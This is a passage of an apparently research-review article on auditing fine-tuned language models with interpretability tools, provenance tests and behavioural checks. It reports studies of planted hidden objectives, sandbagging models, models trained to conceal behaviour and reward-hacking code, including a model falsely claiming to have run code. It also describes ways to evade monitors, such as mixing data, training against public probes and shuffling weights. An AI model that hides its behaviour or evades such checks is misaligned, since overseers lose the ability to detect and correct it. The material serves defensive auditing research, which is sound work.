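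The method is still useful when an adapter's description is empty, because the token list suggests a subject that the auditor can question the model about. The auditor also doesn't need to know which model the derivative was directly fine-tuned from. In a further test on five sets of false facts and two models, Minder, Slocum and colleagues subtracted the activations of the pretrained base model instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then also included the effects of all the chat training, but the agent did about as well as before.

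### Why the traces are so clear

A model trained on baking represents baking even while it processes an unrelated web page. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every training example concerns the same subject and the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time.

They tested this by removing the shift. With d as the average difference at one position, they replaced the derivative's activation with

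h_new = P h_source + (I − P) h_derivative, where P = ddᵀ/‖d‖².

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along d, so h_new has the source model's value in that one direction and the derivative's values in all others. This replacement raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, where the shift had been harmful. In Gemma, it raised the loss on ordinary text slightly, about as much as the same replacement along control directions did.

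If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 documents of false facts and added ordinary web text. Even 4,000 added samples weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The Qwen and Gemma models still learned most of the false facts, while Llama learned them less well. Training on fewer documents also weakened the traces, but it too made the models learn the false facts less well.

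An empty result is therefore poor evidence that a fine-tuned model is harmless. A developer might mix in general data to preserve the model's other abilities, and someone else could do the same to hide a behaviour. Ordinary chat tuning left few traces or none, and fine-tuning vision-language models for a broader domain left partial ones. Averaging over random text would also miss a change that occurs only after a rare trigger, unless training also shifted the activations on other inputs.

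The result also affects how to read other experiments with planted behaviours, because researchers usually plant a behaviour by training on a small, uniform dataset, which leaves the clearest traces. A method that finds such a behaviour may be detecting a subject present in nearly every activation, and it could do much worse on a derivative trained on mixed data. This concern applies to both of the other methods, whose tests used small adapters trained for a single purpose.

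### A second dictionary for the remainder

Wu and Che's reference atlas starts from a panel of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. All four process the same text, but their tokenisers split it differently, so Wu and Che match tokens by their character positions in the text. A single encoder takes the four activations and produces one list z of feature strengths. A separate decoder for each model then rebuilds that model's activation from z. Training used 150 million tokens.

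To attach a new model, the auditor runs neutral text through the panel to get z and through the new model to get its activation h. The auditor then fits a matrix D that makes Dz as close to h as possible. This is a regression with a penalty on large entries, and the encoder doesn't change. In one experiment, 300 documents with 52,622 matched tokens were enough to fit it. What the fit leaves over is the remainder

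r = h − Dz.

Finally, the auditor trains a small second dictionary on r.

The panel's activations alone determine z, the list of active atlas features, so Dz predicts the new model's activation from how four other models represent the same text. Suppose that for a recipe Dz is (2, 0, 0), where the first coordinate stands for desserts and the second for advertising. If the new model's activation is (2, 3, 4), the remainder is (0, 3, 4). This includes both the new third direction and advertising, an old feature active on an unexpected input. An ordinary dictionary would list advertising among its active features and leave only the third coordinate in its reconstruction error.

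If the panel contained only the source model, and its activation were used directly in place of Dz, the remainder would be the activation difference δ from the first method. The atlas instead uses a prediction from several models as its reference, and the second dictionary breaks the remainder into features, whereas the first method averages it.

Wu and Che built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen2.5, then attached the missing model to each. This is harder than attaching a derivative of a panel model, which they did not test. Because the first atlas was built without Mistral, the remainder contained everything that distinguishes Mistral from the other developers' models, as well as anything an adapter had added. The atlas left 59% of the unmodified Mistral model's variance unexplained.

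### Three planted objectives in two models

For their main test, Wu and Che trained LoRA adapters on both Mistral and Qwen with three hidden objectives: promoting the fictional dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles (part of an ancient theory of planetary motion), and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity. For each altered model, they collected answers to prompts that bring out the objective and answers to matched harmless prompts. They trained a second dictionary of 4,096 features on the remainders from both sets, then ranked the features by how much more active they were on the first set.

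They repeated this with three random seeds on each of the two models, averaging each run over the three objectives. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, they also tried two alternatives, an ordinary dictionary trained from scratch on the altered model and a crosscoder.

| Method (Mistral only) | Training for each new model | Average rank of the planted objective | Median activation ratio, objective to control |
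|---|---|---|---|
| New dictionary | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 |
| Atlas and second dictionary | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 | 8.5 |

The atlas requires much less training, although it also requires running four panel models on every text in the audit. The advantage in rank matters less than it appears to, because reading twelve feature descriptions instead of one takes an auditor only a few more minutes. The last column also shows that the alternatives' top six features separated the two sets of answers slightly better. The crosscoder compared the altered Mistral model with Llama, whereas an auditor would compare a derivative with its own source model. That would be a fairer test.

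The search also relied on prior knowledge, since the ranking depends on knowing which prompts to contrast. The adapters expressed their objective in every answer to the prompts designed to elicit it, so anyone who had those answers could have found the dessert brand by reading them. The experiment shows that, given examples of a behaviour, the second dictionary can isolate it in one feature. That feature may be tied to particular phrases, because in the one case that Wu and Che describe in detail, the dictionary had 17,056 token positions to learn from, about four per feature.

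Wu and Che then tested whether the features cause the behaviour. They combined the directions of the top six features and subtracted the combined direction from the activations at every step while the model wrote. The share of answers with the planted objective fell from 100% to 59% at strength 14, to 5% at 15 and to zero at 16. Subtracting it only from the prompt's activations had no effect. They warn that such interventions can make answers generic. Their check on harmless prompts could not detect this because it only counted answers with the planted objective, and there were none even before the intervention.

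### Outside which panel

Wu and Che also looked for unplanned differences in the ordinary Qwen2.5 model. They trained a second dictionary on neutral web text and compared its features on 96 political transcripts and 96 neutral ones. The features that stood out concerned emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights. Suppressing them reduced refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%. It had essentially no effect on answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather.

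These features are "outside the panel" only relative to the models in it: Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo, which Wu and Che describe as Western-trained. If the panel had included a model with training closer to Qwen's, the atlas might have captured the same features, leaving none for the second dictionary to find. The choice of panel also affects how much variance the atlas leaves unexplained. For the same Qwen model, this was 53% when the panel included Qwen and 73% when it didn't.

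The reverse problem is more serious for safety. A flaw that every panel model has becomes part of the shared features, so it no longer counts as unusual. Activation differences have the same weakness, because anything already wrong with the source model cancels in the subtraction. Both methods can show only that a derivative departs from its reference, so the auditor needs a separate reason to trust the reference.

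### Descriptions in words

A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in prose, whereas a dictionary represents them as a list of features. One language model, the verbaliser, reads an activation h and writes a short paragraph about it. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the paragraph and produces a vector ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, which rewards the verbaliser for describing what the activation contains. Nobody has to label features afterwards, but training such a pair is expensive, so an auditor would want to reuse an existing one.

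Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested reusing verbalisers on fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned each of the four open-weight models that had public trained verbalisers with three LoRA adapters. Each adapter taught the model to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. They then applied the unchanged verbalisers to every token of the adapted models' transcripts and counted how often the description contained the secret word.

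| Source model | Own secret word, all tokens | Another adapter's word, all tokens | Own secret word, shared prompt | Another adapter's word, shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 1.9% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.8% | 0.2% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | under 0.1% | 25.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 0.2% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The usual objection to such tools, which Torrielli and colleagues cite from Jakkli and colleagues, is that a verbaliser may only restate the text. An activation contains much information about nearby words, so a language model could reconstruct the passage from it and comment on the reconstruction. An auditor would then learn nothing from the description that they couldn't learn by reading the transcript.

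The last two columns of the table address this objection because they cover only the user's message and the chat template, which were identical for the three adapters of each source model. On one prompt asking for the secret word, the verbaliser for Gemma 3 12B described a word puzzle about the moon, a ship, or snow and weather, depending on which adapter was loaded. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations. The secret word appeared in only 3 of the 384 transcripts.

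This shows that restating the text can't explain these results, but it may explain others. The same study applied the verbalisers to unmodified models that were lying or telling the truth. For Llama, two-thirds of the descriptions that mentioned deception came from system messages (the instructions placed before a conversation), mostly ones that told the model to lie. Those descriptions could be paraphrasing the instruction. Within the model's replies, descriptions mentioned deception at 4.5% of tokens in lies and 0.6% in honest answers, which is a real difference but a much weaker signal than the secret words gave.

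The secret-word adapters are also favourable test cases. They are the same type as six of the 33 models on which activation differences worked, so the verbalisers may have been picking up the constant trace that narrow training leaves. This would fit the finding that the word was already readable in the user's message, before the model began hinting. One could test this explanation by training the adapters on mixed data, or by subtracting the average activation difference before applying the verbaliser.

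An auditor who didn't know the secret would have to notice it among many irrelevant descriptions, since at least 73% of them don't contain the word. To find it, the auditor could run the source model on the same prompts and look for words that the verbaliser uses far more often for the derivative. The auditor could also compare the reconstructor's error on the two models. If it is much larger on the derivative, the descriptions probably leave something out.

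Generating the descriptions is slow. Each takes about 130 tokens, and the secret-word transcripts averaged about 70 tokens, so describing every token in one short conversation means generating about 9,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that describing only 5% of the tokens produced at least one relevant description 96% as often as describing all of them, if a simple statistical model chose the tokens by their place in the chat. Random choice achieved 59%. But they had trained the statistical model on descriptions already marked as relevant or irrelevant to the secret word, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such examples.

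### What each method requires

| | Activation differences | Atlas and second dictionary | Descriptions in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models needed | The source model, run once | Every panel model, run on every text | A verbaliser built for the source model |
| Training on each derivative | None | A linear map and a small dictionary | None |
| Prompts used in the tests | Random web text, plus 20 ordinary requests for steering | Prompts that bring out the objective, and harmless ones | Prompts that include requests for the secret |
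| What someone has to read | Five token lists and some steered answers | The top-ranked features, which have no descriptions yet | A paragraph for each token examined |
| Likely to miss | Broad or mixed training | Anything the panel shares | Changes that the verbaliser cannot put into words |

A language model can do much of the reading, as the GPT-5 agent did, but someone still has to judge whether what it reports is harmful. The third method is also limited by the availability of trained verbalisers, which Torrielli and colleagues could find for only four open-weight models. By contrast, an auditor can compute activation differences for any derivative whose source model is public.

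The methods may be more useful together. Activation differences need no examples of the suspected behaviour, but the second dictionary works best with them. An auditor could use the token lists to guess what a derivative was trained on, write prompts about that subject, and then train the second dictionary on the answers or apply the verbaliser to them. With the source model as the reference throughout, this would take far fewer resources than training a new full dictionary. None of the three studies tried such a combination, and it would fail at the first step if the derivative's training data were too varied to leave a readable trace.

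## Fine-tuning that is meant to hide behaviour

Most experiments so far used fine-tuned models whose makers had no reason to care what an auditor's probe or dictionary would show. A producer with something to hide can choose weights intended to evade the tool. A clean result is then weak evidence that the model is harmless, though an alarm is still worth investigating.

### Three kinds of producer

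An honest producer fine-tunes a model for a legitimate purpose and gets a model that roughly matches its description. A careless producer also doesn't mean to deceive anyone, but trains on data that damages the model, like the bad health advice that made versions of GPT-4o misaligned. A deceptive producer wants to hide a particular behaviour from the audit.

Neither honest nor careless producers choose a model's weights for their effect on a probe. The probe's errors on their models are therefore accidental, and an auditor can estimate how often they happen by testing similar derivatives. The public updates that Shire and Kim tested, Duan's adapters and the distilled models that Tsatsos studied are all of this kind. Error rates from such models don't apply to a derivative that its producer released because the probe had missed its behaviour.

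Experiments with planted behaviours come closer to testing deception, but the models usually aren't trained to hide the behaviour from the auditor's tools. Wu and Che, for example, trained models to promote a dessert brand, but not to keep the promotion out of the auditor's features. Their success in detecting the promotion shows that a tool can find a behaviour that nobody has tried to hide from it.

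### Why a clean result is weak evidence

The argument against relying on a clean result has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A fixed tool reads a fixed part of the activation.
2. If the tool is public, the producer can know which part.
3. Many different internal arrangements can produce the same outputs.
4. A clean result therefore limits only what the tool reads, and the derivative may still have the behaviour.

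The first premise is true for a linear probe because the probe reads a single direction. A dictionary covers much more of the activation, and its reconstruction error gives some warning of what it misses. But nobody can follow 65,536 features on every prompt, so in practice an auditor watches a short list, and a clean result means only that the features on that list did not activate.

The second premise depends on the auditor's choice of tool. Anyone can download a public suite such as Gemma Scope, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that an audit can fail when what the auditor relies on is public. The paper considers a company that answers an auditor's queries and wants to conceal discrimination. The auditor has a set of models that would be plausible for the task, and treats answers that fit none of them as a sign of manipulation.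 If the company knows the set, it can appear honest by returning the answers of a model in the set that is also fair. The proof requires only that at least one such model exists.

This supports the argument about inherited tools only by analogy. A company that answers queries can return whatever it likes, whereas the producer of an open-weight model has to find weights that produce both the hidden behaviour and clean readings. The third premise implies that such weights often exist. Nguyen and colleagues found that different training methods produce refusal through different directions and components, which gives that premise some support.

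This flexibility has a limit. If a derivative keeps the source model's output layer but gives different answers, its final activations must differ too. A producer may be able to hide a behaviour from one tool, but not from every possible tool while the behaviour occurs. On prompts that don't trigger the behaviour, there may be nothing to find.

### A defence that constrained twenty features

The best evidence for the third premise comes from *BLOCK-EM*, in which Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by stopping fine-tuning from strengthening the features that cause it. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a public dictionary for layer 20 made by the interpretability company Goodfire.

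They first fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice and looked for features whose strength changed. From these they kept 20 that could cause misalignment in the original model when steered one way and reduce it in the fine-tuned model when steered the other way. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

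max(0, z_new − z_source)²,

where z_new and z_source are the feature's strengths in the model under training and in a frozen copy of the original. If the feature has strength 2 in the original and 5 in the new model, the penalty is 9. If it falls to 1, the penalty is zero. For features that fall with misalignment, the signs are reversed. A weight λ sets how much the total penalty counts against the ordinary training loss.

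Without the penalty, one pass through the training data made 40% of answers to unrelated test prompts misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and 2.8% with λ = 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. The same 20 features also worked on other training sets. At an intermediate λ, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six subjects, while incoherent answers rose by only 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give bad advice in the subject they were trained on almost as well as they did without the penalty.

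Misalignment came back when training continued. After two passes with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, even though the penalty had stayed near zero throughout. An auditor who checked only those 20 features for the changes linked to misalignment would have found almost none.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. One is that the features had changed meaning, so the penalty no longer acted on what it was meant to. They think this is unlikely because the dictionary still reconstructed the activations well. That is weak evidence, since a dictionary can reconstruct activations just as well after its features have changed meaning.

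Two tests indicate that the cause of the misalignment was already present at layer 20 and that the later layers were not enough to produce it by themselves. Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze all the layers after layer 20. When they replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activation with the original model's at every token it wrote, misalignment fell to zero without making the answers incoherent.

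The evidence favours the remaining possibility, other directions in the same layer. A new search of the dictionary found 20 further features that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, with a little over half the effect of the original 20. Training with a combined list of 100 features kept misalignment lower throughout. Some of that improvement may come from the list's length alone, because longer lists generally reduced misalignment more.

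This experiment used ordinary training on bad advice, with no attempt to deceive an auditor, and that was enough to bring the behaviour back while the chosen features stayed inactive. The researchers could still use the dictionary to find part of the new mechanism, but they did so by comparing the original model with one they already knew was misaligned.

Shire and Kim report that earlier researchers have also trained models to evade activation monitors, including monitors not used in training. In their own experiments, two automatic checks missed a deliberate change to one harm category, but a check on labelled harmful prompts detected it.

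### What alarms and clean results are worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 derivatives are dangerous, and a tool flags 5% of the harmless ones, 90% of the dangerous ones made by careless producers, and none of those made by deceptive producers. The table compares the results when careless producers made all the dangerous derivatives with the results when deceptive producers made half of them.

| | All 100 careless | 50 careless, 50 deceptive |
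|---|---|---|
| Flagged: harmless / dangerous | 45 / 90 | 45 / 45 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 67% | 50% |
| Clean: harmless / dangerous | 855 / 10 | 855 / 55 |
| Chance that a clean model is dangerous | 1.2% | 6.0% |

Before the test, each derivative had a 10% chance of being dangerous. When some producers are deceptive, a flag still raises that chance fivefold, but a clean result lowers it only from 10% to 6%. The auditor also can't know the figures in the right column, because they depend on how many producers are deceptive.

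The arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee that alarms stay informative, because all 45 flags would be false if every dangerous derivative came from a deceptive producer. The more important difference between an alarm and a clean result is that an alarm gives the auditor something specific to check. It identifies a prompt or a feature, so the auditor can read the model's answers, try related prompts or steer the feature to see what happens. If the behaviour appears, the finding no longer depends on the tool.

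### An audit of models built to mislead

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* shows how hard the follow-up can be. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless their input contained a password, and three were benign. Some models of each kind also had harmless quirks meant to cause false alarms. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

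In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly: Oak, which was sandbagging. They flagged all three benign models and judged only Cedar, the other sandbagging model, fit to deploy. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models. They then identified Cedar as sandbagging but no longer classified Oak correctly, and finished with two of five right.

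The probes correctly flagged Cedar, whose deception scores were clearly raised across many tasks, but the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. They had reason to be cautious, because the probes also fired on harmless double negatives in two models, one benign and one sandbagging, and failed to detect Oak's sandbagging. The rules barred the first team from training models against such probes, so a producer who knew the auditor's tools might be better at evading them.

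These probes were newly trained on each model's own activations. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried a tool inherited from the source model of both sandbagging models, Goodfire's dictionary for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. One feature, described as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, was more active on evaluations than on ordinary chat, and this difference was larger than in the source model.

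That looks like a useful lead, but its strength was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging. The unmodified Llama model could also have looked suspicious, because its most active feature on the evaluations concerned refusing unethical requests, although it refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues remained divided over whether the dictionary would have helped. None of the benign models came from the same source, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly flag a benign derivative.

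### Tools the producer has not seen

An auditor can keep a tool private so that the producer cannot test a derivative against it before release. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the risk when a company knows how it will be tested. According to a Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then found no scams, even though Meta had not applied a general filter for them.

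Godinot and colleagues calculate that if an auditor sends 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers (0.01 × 200). They propose making the company answer a much larger set of queries without learning which answers count towards the audit. The company then has to falsify more answers, so the auditor is more likely to catch it.

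Their protocol is for models that a company runs on its own servers. It tries to recreate an advantage that auditors of open weights already have, since the producer can't change a downloaded copy after seeing the test. A tool that the auditor builds after the release can't have influenced that release. The tool may still miss the behaviour, and if the auditor publishes the tool, the producer can prepare for it in the next version.

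Training a private dictionary takes compute, but an auditor can reuse it on many derivatives of the same source model. The greater drawback is that auditors can no longer share the dictionary, and outsiders can't check its results. Private probes take very little compute to train, but a probe trained on public prompts is only partly secret, because the producer can train a similar one. Private prompts are harder to imitate. Shire and Kim warn that their labelled prompts give protection only in the harm categories they cover, and only while the attacker doesn't know the prompts.

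### Refitting on the derivative

Refitting a probe usually takes little work and can recover a signal that fine-tuning has moved, while a new dictionary takes a lot of work to train and interpret. Both still require examples. If a fine-tuned model misbehaves only when a secret phrase appears, the auditor has no activations from the misbehaviour to train on. To judge what counts as a high score, the auditor also needs text on which the model is known to behave normally. Taylor and colleagues found this difficult with untrusted models. One benign model looked suspicious when the auditors used a small set of ordinary conversations as the baseline, but not when they used a larger and more varied set.

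### Comparing the derivative with its source

An auditor who has the source model can look for what fine-tuning changed without deciding in advance which features matter. Comparing the two models' activations is one way to do this, though it requires running both models on the same text. The auditors in the sandbagging game could not make this comparison because they were not allowed to work out which models the five came from. In the later analysis, Cedar's deception scores were significantly higher than its source model's, so the comparison would have strengthened the correct warning.

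Finding changes from the base model doesn't settle whether a fine-tuned model hides harmful behaviour, because harmless quirks also show up as changes, and varied training data can blur the traces of harmful ones. A deceptive producer may also name the wrong parent in the platform's base_model field. The auditor can check this claim without prompts by comparing the model's weights with those of likely parents.

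### Testing behaviour directly

Behavioural tests examine what a derivative does, so it doesn't matter which internal route produces the behaviour. They have also done better than interpretability tools in one large comparison. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an auditing agent different tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour hidden in a test model. The three best tools all used the model's text and had success rates of 58%, 53% and 52%. Tools that use activations raised average success from 40% to 47% on some models, but dictionaries gave little benefit on any type of model.

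The sandbagging game is a reason not to rely on that ranking, because reading transcripts and varying prompts misled its auditors. The game's models imitated a weaker model's mistakes, so their answers revealed little. Behavioural tests also fail when the auditor doesn't find the input that triggers the behaviour.

Fine-tuning the derivative again can reduce that problem. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a suspect model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with fewer changes than one that doesn't. They measure

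recovered share = (behaviour score with limited training) / (behaviour score with all parameters trainable).

One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was known to claim, in rare cases, that it had run code when it had not. With 5% of parameters trainable, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had ever found in the model. The method also distinguished five purpose-built models from their harmless counterparts after ten prompting attacks had failed to do so. It distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the model they came from as well, but Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly.

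The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but has to name the behaviour and supply examples of it. The source model is a natural control for a derivative. In the *AuditBench* test, each behaviour took 70 short training runs, one for each combination of seven parameter shares, five random seeds and two models. An auditor could reuse the source model's 35 runs for every derivative, which leaves 35 new runs per derivative for each suspected behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

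Training can also remove a behaviour without reliably showing which models had it. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored both sandbagging models to full performance on the task in question. It also raised one benign model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, which helped keep that model under suspicion.

All this takes people's time as well as compute. The auditors in the game spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, a thousand derivatives would take one person about 27 years, working 1,800 hours a year. Inherited tools can help auditors decide which derivatives to examine fully, but they may rank a deceptive producer's model as safe. Auditors who use them this way should therefore also fully examine some derivatives chosen at random.

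## What validation would have to show

Before relying on an inherited tool, an auditor would need to know how often it misses bad behaviour in derivatives of a given kind. Measuring this requires test models with planted behaviours, but it only has to be done once for each source model and class of derivative. Every derivative then needs a shorter set of checks to confirm that it belongs to the class and that the tool still works on it. Researchers have tested many of these steps separately. The full protocol is an inference from their results, and none of the experiments described so far tested all of it on inherited tools.

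### Planted behaviours and blind auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and trained it further to conceal that objective. Four teams audited the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to the summary in *AuditBench*. One model and four teams are too few to show how much any single tool contributed, and the teams can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

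*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. Its 56 test models are LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as withholding information from users who might harm animals or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 documents that describe it. All had further training to stop them confessing when asked. Half were trained to imitate answers with the confession removed, and for the other half the training also penalised the original confessions.

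The agent questions a model, with or without one extra tool, then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. Each tool gets 896 runs, 16 per model. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The average effect of adding one of five tools that read or alter activations depended on how the test models had learned the hidden behaviour and how they had learned to conceal it.

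| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success from activation-based tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

A tool can lower success because the agent spends its effort on the tool's output instead of questioning the model. Even a correct lead may not help. On models that cheat at programming by writing code that passes only the known tests, the dictionary found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

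Goodfire built the dictionary for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but the agent saw its output on fine-tuned versions of that model. The dictionary did poorly overall, though on one model that argues against AI regulation it raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8. Two tools that use only text reached 15 in 16 on the same model. *AuditBench* did not include dictionaries trained on the fine-tuned models themselves, so its results can't show whether those would have done better.

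The way a tool presents its findings also affects whether an audit succeeds. Letting the agent write the opening words of the model's answer did not improve on ordinary chat. When a second language model wrote many varied openings and collected the results, the success rate rose to 51.6%. A validation study should therefore test the whole procedure auditors will use, including who reads the tool's output and what they do next.

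### What a validation study would add

To validate an inherited tool, testers would define a class of derivatives, for example LoRA adapters trained on one source model with up to 10,000 conversations. They would then plant behaviours in new models of that class. The training recipes should vary, because average success across tools in *AuditBench* ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Some test models should learn from mixed data, because mixing weakened the traces that Minder, Slocum and colleagues found. Others should show their behaviour only after a trigger.

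The study also needs harmless models made in the same way, which *AuditBench* lacks. Its agent has to name ten behaviours for every model, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless one. Some of the harmless models should have unusual but harmless behaviours, like the decoys in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game.

Testers would run the inherited tool and three alternatives on the same models.

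| Alternative | What it would mean if the inherited tool did no better |
|---|---|
| Probe or dictionary refitted on each test model | Inheritance costs nothing in accuracy |
| Classifier that reads only the text | The activations add nothing |
| Black-box questioning | The auditor doesn't need the tool for these behaviours |

Wu and Che did compare their reused atlas with new dictionaries, but only on three planted objectives in one model.

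Scoring has to be blind, so whoever sets the threshold or chooses the features to watch should not know which models have planted behaviours. They should also fix the rule for calling a model suspicious before seeing any results. Shire and Kim set a useful precedent by keeping a dated list of 137 entries, 107 of them predictions, and reporting the failures too. Models used to develop the tool should not count towards its score. *AuditBench* set aside 12 models, covering six behaviours, for development.

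Planted behaviours, blind auditors and comparisons with black-box questioning are established methods in this field. The other requirements are inferences from the weaknesses of earlier experiments: a study should include harmless counterparts and refitted tools, and should be repeated for each class of derivative.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the tool catches the planted behaviour in all 60 test models. If its true miss rate is q and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − q)⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when

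q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

A perfect score on 60 cases rules out a miss rate above about 5%, at 95% confidence, but the tool could still miss a smaller share of cases.

| Planted cases | Misses | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 19% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

The 60 cases have to be different enough to count separately. A tool that detects flattery in one model will probably detect it in another trained on the same conversations with a new random seed. The 56 models in *AuditBench* cover only 14 behaviours, so a cautious tester would count them as 14 cases. Even if the tool caught all 14, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 19%.

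The limit also applies only to derivatives like those tested. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, for example, missed far more under full fine-tuning than under the adapter training used to calibrate it. The limit also doesn't cover deceptive producers, however many planted cases the study includes.

### Confirming descent from the source model

An auditor can compare weights to test whether a model derives from its claimed parent. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the fact that the order of hidden units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping unit 3 and unit 8, together with all their connections, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Similar units would therefore be in the same positions only by chance in two models trained from different random weights, whereas fine-tuning normally leaves each unit in its place.

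The test compares every unit in one model with every unit in the other, finds the best one-to-one matching, and measures how closely that matching follows the original order. Even with ten units, two unrelated models would match in exactly the original order only once in 10! = 3,628,800 cases, and real layers have thousands of units. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, Zhu and colleagues correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the fine-tuned models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

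A producer could defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second test that realigns the units first. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it separated related pairs from 141 unrelated ones, even when the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch.

A positive result shows that two models share starting weights, but not which is the parent. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct should test positive against both that model and its base model. This matters when an auditor has tools for only one of them, as with the Gemma coding model whose parent was the instruction-tuned version. A model trained from random weights on another model's answers counts as independent, which is the right result here because there is no reason to expect its activations to be arranged like its teacher's.

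A tool built on a base model isn't guaranteed to work on every model derived from it. A producer could reorder the coordinates of the residual stream and rearrange every weight matrix to match. The model's answers would stay the same, but an old probe would multiply its weights by the wrong coordinates. The auditor would have to run the tool to notice this.

Two other methods need only the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one of them, a test that sends random prompts to the derivative, its suspected parent and several unrelated models. The test reports descent if the parent's next token matches the derivative's significantly more often than any unrelated model's does. In collections covering more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives.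 The paper mainly evaluates the test for producers who do not try to evade it. An auditor who has the weights can use the more sensitive weight comparison.

A model produced by merging or by a long chain of fine-tuning has several ancestors. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test whether any model in a pool of candidates is unusually close to the derived model. If so, they move the closest one to a list of ancestors and test the rest again, until none stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. The method can find only ancestors that are in the pool, and its formal guarantee holds only as the number of prompts becomes very large. They tested it on models of up to 3 billion parameters, smaller than many an auditor would examine.

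### Checks on every derivative

After confirming descent, the auditor compares the derivative's configuration with its source's. Shire and Kim looked at seven settings: two for how the model encodes positions, two for how much text it can attend to, and the width, number of layers and vocabulary size. The Mistral update that halved their probe's detection changed one position setting and one attention setting but left the width, number of layers and vocabulary size the same. The auditor should also compare the chat templates. Differences between graphics processors seem to matter less. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types, the false-positive rate changed by no more than 0.3% in relative terms.

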